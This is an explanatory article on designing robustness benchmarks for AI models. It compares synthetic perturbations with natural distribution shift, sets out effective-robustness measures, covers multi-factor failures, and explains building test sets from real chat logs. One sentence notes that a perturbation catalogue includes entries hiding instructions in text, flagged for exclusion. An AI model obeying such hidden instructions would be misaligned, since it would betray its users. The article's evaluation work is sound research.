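# Building robustness benchmarks from natural distribution shift and multi-factor failures in user interaction

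## What a robustness benchmark measures and why most alter inputs artificially

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well an AI system keeps its performance when its inputs or circumstances change in ways it should be able to handle. A chatbot that can answer a question about income tax should still answer it when the person asking misspells a word or takes several messages to get to the point. Ordinary benchmarks mostly consist of clean, edited questions asked once, so a system can score well on them without being robust.

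The test consists of a task, a reference set, a shifted set, a verifier and a comparison of scores. If a company is testing a customer-service model, the task might be to answer questions about orders. The reference set is a collection of such questions from the distribution, or overall mix of inputs, that the developers used to train or first test the model. The shifted set is a collection for the same task from a mix that differs in some way. The verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each response passes. The company then compares the model's scores on the two sets. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the European Union's AI Act, traces the same arrangement to an international technical report on neural networks, which defines robustness in the statistical sense as a limited drop in performance relative to an unperturbed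 reference set.

Comparing the scores takes some care. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two image classifiers. Model A scores 80% on the reference set and 75% on the shifted set, while model B scores 90% and 76%. They call A the more robust, since it loses 5 points where B loses 14, although anyone choosing a model for the changed conditions would still pick B by a point. Models that do better on one set usually do better on the other, so Taori and colleagues fit a curve through ordinary models that predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the reference set. They then count only what a model achieves beyond the prediction, and call this effective robustness:

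effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy predicted from the reference set

If the curve predicts 70% for a model and the model scores 73%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or first test a system and the data it receives later. Sometimes only the inputs change. For example, a shop trains an assistant on customers' emails, and customers then start sending text messages full of abbreviations. The returns policy hasn't changed, so the right answers stay the same. In other cases the right answer changes. If the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, the old answer becomes wrong even though customers are asking the same questions.

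*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), that leaves the relation between inputs and answers, p(y|x), unchanged, and concept shift as a change in that relation. Changes in language can cause concept shift without any change of policy. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

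A robustness benchmark should normally contain only covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input does not. If the correct answers change and the builder doesn't update the answer key, the verifier marks correct responses as failures. If the builder does update the key, the benchmark tests whether the model's knowledge is current, which is worth measuring but is different from robustness.

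Builders can either find a shifted set or make one, and most make one. They do this by applying synthetic perturbations, which are deliberate alterations of existing test items, such as added noise, typos or a paraphrase. Builders who find a shifted set use a natural shift, which is a distribution shift in unaltered real data, such as photographs from a different source or prompts from a later year. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies natural shifts in what people type to a chatbot.

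### Why builders alter existing items

Most benchmarks alter inputs artificially for practical reasons. A naturally shifted test set requires collecting and labeling new data, while a synthetic one needs only an existing benchmark and a function to alter its inputs. The original labels usually remain correct, the builder can adjust the severity, and anyone with the code can repeat the test exactly. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) notes that synthetic samples are cheaper to gather and that researchers often use them as a proxy for natural ones. The evidence on whether they are a good proxy is mixed.

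*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known example, ImageNet-C, which is built from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs for object recognition. It uses 15 algorithms that damage an image with noise, blur, simulated weather or digital faults such as heavy compression. Each algorithm is applied to ImageNet's existing validation images at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. The damage doesn't change which object an image shows, so the original labels could be reused. ImageNet-C measures average performance under common damage, while worst-case performance is measured with adversarial examples, which are alterations that an attacker computes to defeat a particular classifier.

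For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. They divide because some corruptions are harder than others; fog, for example, hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. The average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but its error on clean images was lower by a larger proportion, at 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before comparing, they found negligible change in robustness between the two generations of classifier.

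They also discouraged researchers from training on the corruptions, but this has become hard to avoid. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a vast collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur and compression damage. Training on such a collection exposes a model to the test conditions, and scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. A distribution shift depends on both the training data and the test data, so an alteration that was a shift in 2019 may no longer be one. Li and colleagues responded with six new distortions, including images rebuilt from mosaic tiles and images covered in stickers. These are harder, and they are rare on the web because they are highly artificial. Builders who keep ahead of the training data in this way make their test images less like anything a camera would produce.

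Text benchmarks are built the same way. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) adds typing errors, doubled letters or missing letters to 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question, so one question set yields nine more. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters eight public benchmarks with typos, stray characters, added personas and paraphrases. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and in 63% of cases a single perturbation changed the ranking of the models. The alterations must not change the expected answer or remove information needed to reach it. A language model judged samples, and three expert annotators checked samples of the alterations most likely to do harm; 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

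Researchers write their own alterations for each such study, so "typos" in one may not be the same edit as "typos" in another. To fix this, *perturber* (Tran, 2026) offers a common catalogue of 68 text perturbations in 11 families, separate from any particular benchmark. They include dropped apostrophes, British spellings, doubled spaces and letters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin ones. One family is a control that returns the text unchanged. A few entries hide instructions in the text and are flagged so that robustness tests can leave them out. Each call applies one perturbation and takes a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Tran ran all 63 deterministic perturbations 20 times across five seeds and always got identical output. Rewrites that need a language model, such as paraphrases, are not guaranteed to be reproducible.

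Tran also measured whether the alterations preserve meaning. A language model compared 313 pairs of original and altered text, and Tran recorded each pair's edit distance to check that the model was not just approving texts that had barely changed. Alterations to formatting, surface conventions such as quotation marks, and padding at the start and end of the text always passed. Word-level alterations passed 74% of the time. The mean was 0.67 for all perturbations that Tran counts as legitimate tests of robustness and 0.15 for perturbations that change the content.

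The gap shows that the judge can tell the groups apart, but 0.67 is not high for a property the whole method depends on. Tran attributes much of the shortfall to families that score low by design, such as one that puts an emotional plea before the question, and to a family that rewrites data schemas and had very few suitable inputs. All 313 pairs come from just six source texts. The judge also sometimes accepted changes in meaning, as in one worked example where "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France" and was passed as the same. Benchmark builders who take perturbations from a catalogue still have to check them on the actual test items.

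Even when a very small edit preserves a question's meaning, it can change a model's answer. In an example from Tran's preview of a larger study, a model asked which option is not a form of precipitation correctly picked wind, but it picked snow when "of" was misspelled as "off". Swaps of this kind changed about fifty of each model's 1,172 answers. Average accuracy stayed almost the same on every model Tran tested because some wrong answers became right while some right ones became wrong. Comparing average scores would not reveal these changes. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly includes consistency in its definition of robustness, alongside performance.

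### What the method leaves out

A catalogue of artificial changes can contain only those that somebody thought to program. Taori and colleagues point out that real images vary in scene, lighting and type of object in ways that nobody has precisely defined, because nobody created them. Text also varies in this way. Seegmiller and Preum describe new users and new tasks arriving after a model's release. A typo generator cannot supply either, because it only adds typos to existing questions. Paraphrasing by a language model seems more flexible, but Romanou and colleagues suspect that it may standardise the wording and so make questions easier.

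Benchmarks also tend to apply perturbations one at a time, while real conditions overlap. *TESTNAV* (2026) criticizes ImageNet-C and the well-known test suites CheckList (for language) and ReCode (for code) for largely testing each alteration in isolation. Tran's tool can chain perturbations, but the caller has to choose which ones and in what order.

A factor is a condition that a test can vary, such as the user's dialect or the length of the conversation. If one factor lowers a model's score by 5 points and another also lowers it by 5, adding them gives a predicted loss of 10 points when both are present. The interaction effect is the difference between this prediction and the actual loss, which may be larger or smaller. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) tested models on English in the style of second-language speakers, on typos,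 and on both at once. The combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses on two multiple-choice benchmarks, about equal to the sum on a set of mathematics problems, and slightly larger on one open-ended benchmark.

The drop is far larger for robots. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that robot-control models succeeded 69.6% to 99.2% of the time under certain single disturbances, but only 9.2% to 12.9% of the time under two or three together. The paper cautions that a combined score below the worst single score does not prove an interaction, because independent failures also accumulate. But independent failures cannot explain a drop this large, since three independent disturbances, each with a 69.6% success rate, would still leave a success rate of about 34%.

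Fixed test sets also omit conversation. Their items stay the same whatever the model does, whereas a person reacts to each answer. A person asks a follow-up question when an answer is vague, and may correct a wrong answer or fail to notice the error. Using real data does not necessarily solve this. Seegmiller and Preum use real prompts, but only the first message of each conversation. To capture reactions, a builder needs a reactive test, in which the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. This usually requires a simulated user, a language model that plays the person's part.

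Failures in conversation often have more than one cause. A multi-factor failure is one that occurs, or becomes much more likely, only when two or more factors are present together or in sequence. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant copes well with customers who write in broken English, and asks for a child's weight when a fluent customer forgets to mention it. But when a customer writes in broken English and leaves out the weight, the assistant guesses a weight and recommends a dose. This assistant would pass two tests that each vary only one factor.

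When the factors follow one another, the failure builds up over several steps. A traveller tells a booking assistant "next Friday", and the assistant takes it to mean this Friday and finds a hotel for that night. The traveller, who has not noticed, asks it to clear any appointments that clash with the trip, and it cancels the wrong day's meetings. Each later step was reasonable given the one before, and a test of any single step would have found nothing wrong except the date.

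*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) reviews 40 safety benchmarks for agents, meaning AI systems that use tools and take actions. It sorts them under ten categories of risk. One category, robustness and reliability, covers error cascading (an early mistake that spreads and grows through the rest of a plan), actions based on invented facts, and inconsistent behaviour when a request is reworded. None of the 40 benchmarks had this as its primary category, though seven touched on it secondarily. Each of the other nine categories was the primary concern of at least three benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to a habit of judging single actions or outcomes once, in a sandbox, with very little repetition under altered conditions.

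The search behind this finding ended in March 2026 and left out benchmarks that measure only how well agents perform, as well as tests of models that take no actions, so it doesn't cover work such as *Brittlebench*. One author assigned the categories, and no second person coded them independently. Within those limits, a count of zero is still striking. Li and colleagues recommend new benchmarks with at least five paraphrases of each test case and plans of at least five tool calls, long enough for an early error to spread. They also report that nobody had compared the results of these safety benchmarks with records of incidents in real deployments, so how well the scores predict failures in actual use (their predictive validity) is unknown.

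## Whether results on synthetic perturbations carry over to real data

If synthetic tests gave the same results as real data, benchmark builders would have little reason to collect real data. To check this, researchers test many models on both and see whether the models most robust to artificial changes are also the most robust to natural ones. The result depends heavily on how they measure robustness, because a generally better model tends to do better on every test.

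### Separating robustness from accuracy

Effective robustness removes that general advantage by counting only the accuracy beyond what the curve for ordinary models predicts. Ordinary models are those that developers trained in the standard way, without trying to make them robust. Taori and colleagues call the curve the baseline and write β(x) for the shifted accuracy it predicts at reference accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then:

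ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the reference set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set. The curve becomes a straight line if both accuracies are put on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy x with the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, ln(x / (1 − x)). The baseline then has just two numbers to estimate, a and b:

logit β(x) = a + b · logit(x)

This example uses classifiers A and B from the previous section, whose scores the table below repeats. Taori and colleagues give no baseline for it, so I assume that moving to the shifted set halves an ordinary model's odds of being right (a = −ln 2 and b = 1). An ordinary model that scores 80% on the original set has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 66.7%. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.

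| Model | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Assumed baseline | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

A does better on the shifted set than an ordinary model of the same accuracy would, and B does worse. The plain drop in accuracy can mislead because it also depends on the model's reference accuracy. Under the same assumed baseline, an ordinary model at 80% loses 13.3 points and one at 90% loses 8.2, although neither is especially robust. A developer who reports a smaller drop may simply have built a more accurate model. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, larger models lost less accuracy, for example, but in one family the advantage of size disappeared after adjusting for reference accuracy (the partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy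 was −0.36).

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has had some robustness treatment with the same model f before the treatment:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose a developer had applied a robustness method to model B and produced model A. Effective robustness would have risen from −5.8 to +8.3, but relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. The method would have made the model slightly worse in the changed conditions and much worse in the original ones. Taori and colleagues call a method useful only if both measures are positive.

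### The 2020 comparison of synthetic and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. Of these classifiers, 78 were ordinary models that served as the baseline, and 86 were models that developers had tried to make robust, for example by training them on corrupted or adversarial images. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2 (a re-collected version of ImageNet's test set), ObjectNet (objects photographed in varied scenes and from varied angles) and video frames. People had checked the labels, and a separate experiment had found that humans are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original. A fully robust classifier should therefore lose almost no accuracy.

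For the ordinary models, reference accuracy predicted shifted accuracy with an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Among the other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions, which explains about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Several models did very well on the synthetic tests but had little or no effective robustness on the re-collected photographs.

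One exception was a natural test that used short runs of video frames that look alike to a person, and counted a model as right only if it was right on every frame. Adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on the two video collections, so withstanding tiny artificial changes apparently helps with tiny natural ones. But among variants of ResNet-50, relative robustness was negative on average, at −8.5 and −0.7 points. Adversarial training had made the networks steadier from frame to frame but less accurate overall.

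Corruptions were also more informative about single video frames than about ImageNetV2, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.52. Taori and colleagues do not explain this, but the reason may be that video frames often contain the blur and compression that the corruptions imitate. Training on JPEG-compressed images raised effective robustness by 5.4 points and relative robustness by 6.3 on the video collection drawn from YouTube, but it did not help consistently on other natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 of relative robustness.

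Robustness to some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than average robustness over all corruptions did. But models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on the re-collected and re-photographed sets.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only treatment that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the baseline.

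### Image-text models and disputes over the baseline

These results are for classifiers from 2020 and earlier, most of them trained only on ImageNet. Many later vision systems build on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. CLIP performs well on natural variants such as sketches, cartoons and renditions, and *AspectCLIP* (2026) treats this as an established strength to improve on.

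It is harder to say how much of that strength is effective robustness. The method assumes that the reference set resembles the models' training data. ImageNet's test set resembles the training data of a model trained on ImageNet, but for a model trained on captioned images from elsewhere, ImageNet is itself a distribution shift. Such a model may score low on ImageNet, so the baseline predicts a low score on the shifted data, and the model looks robust when it beats that prediction. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows this by comparing models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, another large image collection. The two reference sets led to opposite conclusions about which group was more robust. The paper therefore proposes using both reference sets at once, which makes the baseline a plane instead of a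 line. On the logit scale, the models lay close to a single plane, so neither group had much of an advantage.

This difficulty is worse for builders who test chatbots, because they seldom know what the training data contained. They can still choose a reference set, such as last year's prompts, and measure effective robustness relative to it. They should then claim only that a model is robust to the change from last year's prompts to this year's, not that it is robust to new data in general.

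Adversarial training still transfers poorly in these newer models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with versions hardened against adversarial attacks. It tested them on classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel in an image) and questions about images. The hardened versions did worse than ordinary CLIP on difficult natural images in most cases.

Researchers have also questioned the baseline, the close linear relation between reference and shifted accuracy known as accuracy-on-the-line. *CNS-Bench* found a correlation of this kind again in 2025. But *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studied tables converted into the numerical representations that language models use, reports that models trained on uncurated representations can give spurious predictions of performance under shift. A benchmark builder therefore can't assume that a trend found in photographs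 will hold for another kind of data.

A high R², the usual measure of how well a line fits, is not enough to confirm the trend. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data, reports a case where a few models below 40% accuracy produced a high R² although the predictions ranked the models badly. The same could happen to a baseline. If one group of models scores around 30% and another around 85%, a line through both groups will fit well even if reference accuracy predicts nothing within either group. *ODP-Bench* prefers Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the models' order. A builder should look at the plot, calculate the rank correlation and refit the line without the extreme models. The way some test sets are built also bends the trend. ImageNet-A, for instance, consists of images that a particular classifier got wrong, and Taori and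 colleagues had to fit its trend in two pieces.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

An average over many synthetic corruptions may be a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts because some kinds of corruption are overrepresented. A model that withstands one kind of noise usually withstands others, so a benchmark with many kinds of noise counts nearly the same ability several times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a better mixture by training a network on each of 40 corruptions. They considered two corruptions to overlap if training on either one made a network more robust to the other. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and spatial changes such as rotation.

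Laugros and colleagues then drew thousands of random benchmarks from these categories, tested 21 models on them, and compared the results with five natural test sets. Benchmarks of six corruptions from only two categories had a mean correlation of 0.668 with the natural sets. Taking one corruption from each of the six categories raised this to 0.716, and taking three from each raised it to 0.748. ImageNet-C's correlation was 0.702. The correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 when they kept a benchmark's size and categories fixed but made some categories much larger than others.

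The improvement is modest and not uniform. On ImageNetV2, the balanced benchmarks did worse (0.785) than ImageNet-C (0.857), and Laugros and colleagues don't know why.

The figure of 0.857 is far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and the same natural test set. Part of the difference arises because the two studies used different models and corruptions. A larger part probably arises because Laugros and colleagues correlate the plain drop in accuracy. They say that their models had comparable reference accuracies, as this measure requires, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network pretrained on extra data. Any remaining differences in general ability would raise the correlation, whereas effective robustness, the measure Taori and colleagues use, removes them.

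The same question applies to the most favourable recent evidence. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested systems trained to label street scenes on artificially corrupted images and on real images from adverse conditions. Average performance on the two was very strongly correlated, and the paper concludes that researchers need not photograph bad conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same analysis and adds matched pairs, such as artificial and real fog or artificial and real snow, on which performance was also positively correlated.

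This is good evidence for choosing a street-scene system for a foggy city, because the artificial changes directly imitate the real ones and the choice only requires that plain performance on the two be correlated. It is weaker evidence that a new training method adds robustness, because systems that are better overall do better in both fog and sunshine. Someone building a benchmark for the first purpose should also check how well results on the uncorrupted reference images predict the ranking in real fog. If they predict it as well as results on the corrupted images do, the synthetic test has added nothing.

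### Uses that do not depend on prediction

Taori and colleagues say explicitly that their results are not a reason to stop studying synthetic changes. An attacker who alters an image or a prompt is making a synthetic perturbation, so a security test that does the same reproduces the real condition and doesn't need a natural counterpart to justify it.

Synthetic tests also help find causes. Suppose a shop's AI assistant does worse on this year's messages than on last year's. This year's messages are shorter, contain more misspellings and mention new products, so the builder can't tell from the score which change is responsible. If the builder misspells words in last year's messages at this year's rate and the score hardly changes, misspelling alone is an unlikely explanation. The builder still needed the natural set to discover the problem.

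### What the evidence shows for language models

Researchers have run fewer comparisons of this kind on text. Taori and colleagues mention an earlier machine translation study by Belinkov and Bisk, which found that robustness transferred little between artificial and naturally occurring errors in single words. Later work tests this less directly, by comparing different kinds of artificial change with each other.

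*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) altered existing test items in 17 ways, from changing single letters to changing the whole dialect. GPT-4o wrote the alterations and people checked them, leaving about 100 altered items for each kind of change in each task. The study tested five large models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, on six tasks. It also tested three small models, trained specifically for each task, on all but the mathematics and instruction-following tasks.

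The score, U, is the percentage of items on which a model's answer switches between right and wrong after the change. If five of a model's 100 answers become wrong and four become right, its accuracy falls by only one point, but U is 9. The table gives U averaged over the models, with a simple mean of the six tasks in the last column.

| Change | Finding names | Resolving pronouns | Spotting contradictions | Judging sentiment | Mathematics | Following instructions | Mean |
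|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Punctuation | 7.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| Capital letters | 11.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Casual style | 8.8 | 15.8 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Singaporean English | 8.5 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 12.6 | 9.6 |
| Active to passive voice | 7.7 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

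Fluent changes of style, dialect and sentence structure disrupted the models about twice as often as misspellings did. The high mean for the passive voice is due in large part to one task, where changing a sentence to the passive makes it harder to tell whom a pronoun refers to. Without that task its mean is 6.7, still well above the mean for spelling. Negation had the largest effect, with a mean of nearly 20, but adding "not" often changes the right answer. Negation therefore tests whether a model responds to a change in meaning, whereas the other rows mostly test whether its answer stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it.

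Some of the gap probably reflects the amount of text changed. A misspelling alters a letter or two, while a rewrite in Singaporean English can alter most of a sentence. The effects also vary so much by task that no single kind of edit can represent the others. Capital letters, for example, are an important clue for finding names but almost irrelevant to arithmetic.

Otmakhova and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more robust only to superficial changes. Their figures for mathematics only partly support this. Between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, U for spelling fell from 10 to 2 and U for negation only from 22 to 17, but U for casual style also fell, from 16 to 6. Each figure is based on about 100 items, so differences of a few points could be chance.

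*FLUKE* does not measure natural shift, because a language model wrote the changes. Speakers of Singaporean English checked the dialect items but did not write them, and real users from Singapore would also ask about different things. A builder can still learn from the study that a benchmark made only of typos misses wording changes that have larger effects and are common in real use.

### Whether competence is enough

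Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) take a more radical position in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that models become robust on a task as they master it, and that separate robustness tests of any kind may deserve less emphasis.

Nine models with publicly available weights answered 100 questions from each of six sets, which ranged from easy film reviews to graduate-level science. They answered each question under 24 conditions, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is). A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the models and question sets, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

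High accuracy alone doesn't explain the relation. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on each version of a question, it would be right on all 24 only about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48). On the film reviews, the models scored 95% to 97% and answered consistently on 81% to 94% of questions, so their correct answers to easy questions mostly stayed the same however the questions were presented.

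However, the 92.4% figure covers question sets of very different difficulty, and much of it may come from the contrast between easy and hard sets. Models can still differ widely on the same set. On one set of yes-or-no questions, two models from the same family were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of questions and the other on 56%.

A model can also be consistent because it fails every time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues support their case with results from an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, which measures how much a model's score on each question varies. Of the 14 models tested on one of its sets, about financial reports, the one with the highest robustness score was right only 4% of the time.

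Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusions to light changes that preserve meaning. If competence also determined robustness to natural shifts, models with equal accuracy on the reference set should have about equal accuracy on the shifted set, and a model that has nearly mastered the reference set should have nearly mastered the shifted set.

The image results support the first prediction for ordinary models, which lay almost exactly on the baseline, but contradict it for models trained differently. On ImageNet-R, the best of the models trained on extra data scored 29.1 points above what its reference accuracy predicted. This comparison holds reference accuracy fixed, so the difference must have come from something else, most likely the variety of images in the training data.

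If the baseline keeps its shape, an ordinary model approaches 100% on both sets as it improves. Even then, a small drop in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in errors. Under the baseline assumed earlier, a model that scores 97% on the reference set would score 94.2% on the shifted set. Accuracy drops by less than 3 points, but the error rate nearly doubles, from 3% to 5.8%, which would matter a lot for a pharmacy's assistant.

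The competence argument also depends on what counts as the same task. A paraphrased tax question is plainly the same task as the original, but new users may ask about foreign pensions or paste in a photographed form, and a model that has mastered last year's tax questions may never have mastered these. Even if we call these new tasks, which leaves the theory intact, the builder still has to collect the new questions to find out whether the model can handle them. The argument is a reason to run fewer paraphrase and noise tests on tasks that models have mastered, but not to skip natural data.

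### A rule for choosing

A synthetic test is enough if the artificial change is the condition of interest, as with an attack or a known camera fault, or if the aim is to measure the effect of one specified change. The builder needs a test set with natural distribution shift to support a claim about how a system will perform with new users, places or time periods.

A builder who wants to use a synthetic test as a cheap substitute should first run a pilot:

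1. Collect a modest natural set with checked answers. At 80% accuracy, 500 items give a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way and 2,000 items give about 1.8, so a small pilot can detect only large differences.
2. Test as many models as possible on the reference, synthetic and natural sets. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 21 it has to exceed about 0.43.
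3. If the purpose is to choose a model, check whether the synthetic scores rank the models on the natural set better than the reference scores do. If the purpose is to judge a robustness method, fit a baseline for each shifted set and compare effective robustness, then confirm that relative robustness on the natural set is positive.
4. If the synthetic test passes, use it for routine runs, and repeat the pilot when the models' training or the users change. If it fails, report the natural score as the result and keep the synthetic test for finding causes.

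## Building test sets from real prompts that differ by time, place and user group

To learn how well a chatbot will work for new users, developers need real prompts from such users. Seegmiller and Preum built test sets from real prompts with a procedure they call LENS, short for LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift. They divided a large public log of conversations by date, type of user and region, then trained small language models on one part and tested them on another. Others can copy most of the steps, but some of the results are harder to interpret than they look.

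### Choosing a log

Building such a test set requires a log that shows when each prompt arrived, roughly where it came from and which prompts came from the same person. Chatbot companies have this information, but OpenAI notes that privacy usually prevents them from sharing real conversations with outside researchers. Seegmiller and Preum therefore used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models.

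To gather the data for *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models and data. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement on the collection and sharing of their data, then confirm a second message. Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in ten languages. Zhao and colleagues also replaced each internet address with a hash, a code that is always the same for one address but doesn't reveal it.

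This is more consent than most web data comes with, but it has limits. The second message told users plainly that their data might be published, but Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) wonder in *AI Fiction in the Wild* how many people read it or understood what it implied. They also report that later researchers found sensitive details the software had missed, which WildChat's creators then took steps to remove. People whom users mention in their prompts have not given any consent.

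Zhao and colleagues warn that the hashes, combined with browser information, could allow someone to link one user's conversations. Builders need this information to keep one person's prompts from appearing in both the training data and the test, so they can't just delete it. A company working with its own log can reduce the risk by keeping the prompts private and publishing only scores. For a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, removed identifying information before the analysis and reported only aggregate results.

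WildChat's users are also unusual. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a free service without a login may have attracted low-income users, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned and people who wanted to test the models' limits. More than 15% of the conversations came from Russia and 10% from China. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream chatbot, and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, while questions about homes and cars made up 1.2% on WildChat and 4.9% on Copilot.

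A small number of people wrote a large share of WildChat. Gupta and colleagues classified 34% of its English conversations as requests for fiction, but only 7.1% when they counted one conversation per user. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. A test set drawn at random from WildChat therefore represents its traffic much better than its users, and it represents the general public poorly.

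### Splitting by time, user group and region

Seegmiller and Preum started from a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, kept the 479,000 conversations labelled as English, and took the first prompt and first response from each. They then split this collection in three ways:

- **Time.** They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 parts of equal size, which they call months. A model trained on prompts up to one month faces prompts from a later month.
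- **User group.** They sorted users into early, middle and late arrivals, and into low, medium and high numbers of prompts per day, with cut-offs at the 33rd and 66th percentiles. Of the nine combinations, late arrivals with low use had too little data, which left eight groups.
- **Region.** They chose nine states, cities and regions with enough prompts: California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Paris, Moscow, Tokyo and Krasnodar Krai in southern Russia.

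Each pairing of a training set with a different target is one setting. There are 64 settings for time, 56 for user groups (8 × 7) and 72 for regions (9 × 8), or 192 in all. The training sets contain 10,000 prompts each for time and user groups and 5,000 each for regions. Every target has a separate pool of 1,000 test prompts.

Splits by time, place and user group overlap. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months, while the population changed about three times as much because new users behaved differently. A split by time may therefore be largely a split between old and new users. To check whether existing users are changing, a builder can repeat the time split on returning users only.

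### Keeping the training and test sets apart

If a model has already seen a test prompt and a good answer to it, the test measures memory. Seegmiller and Preum kept only unique prompts and excluded each target's test prompts from its training sets. This removes exact copies but not near-copies, which are very common in chat logs because people reuse templates. One well-known template asks the chatbot to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and only the requested picture changes from one message to the next.

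Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. In a later and larger release of WildChat, they found 774 templates, which made up 39% of the data. The most common ones mostly appeared after the period LENS covers, but the Midjourney template, with 145,547 conversations, did not. Seegmiller and Preum use it as an example of how prompts changed over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also reports many repeated prompts, both within and across months, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of anonymous chatbots.

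Two other studies that drew on WildChat used stricter rules. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, removed near-duplicates, which cut 478,498 English conversations to 384,336. They then identified users by hashed address and country and put all of a user's conversations on the same side of the split. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a simpler rule for templates, which groups prompts by their first 100 characters, ignoring spacing, and keeps at most five from each group.

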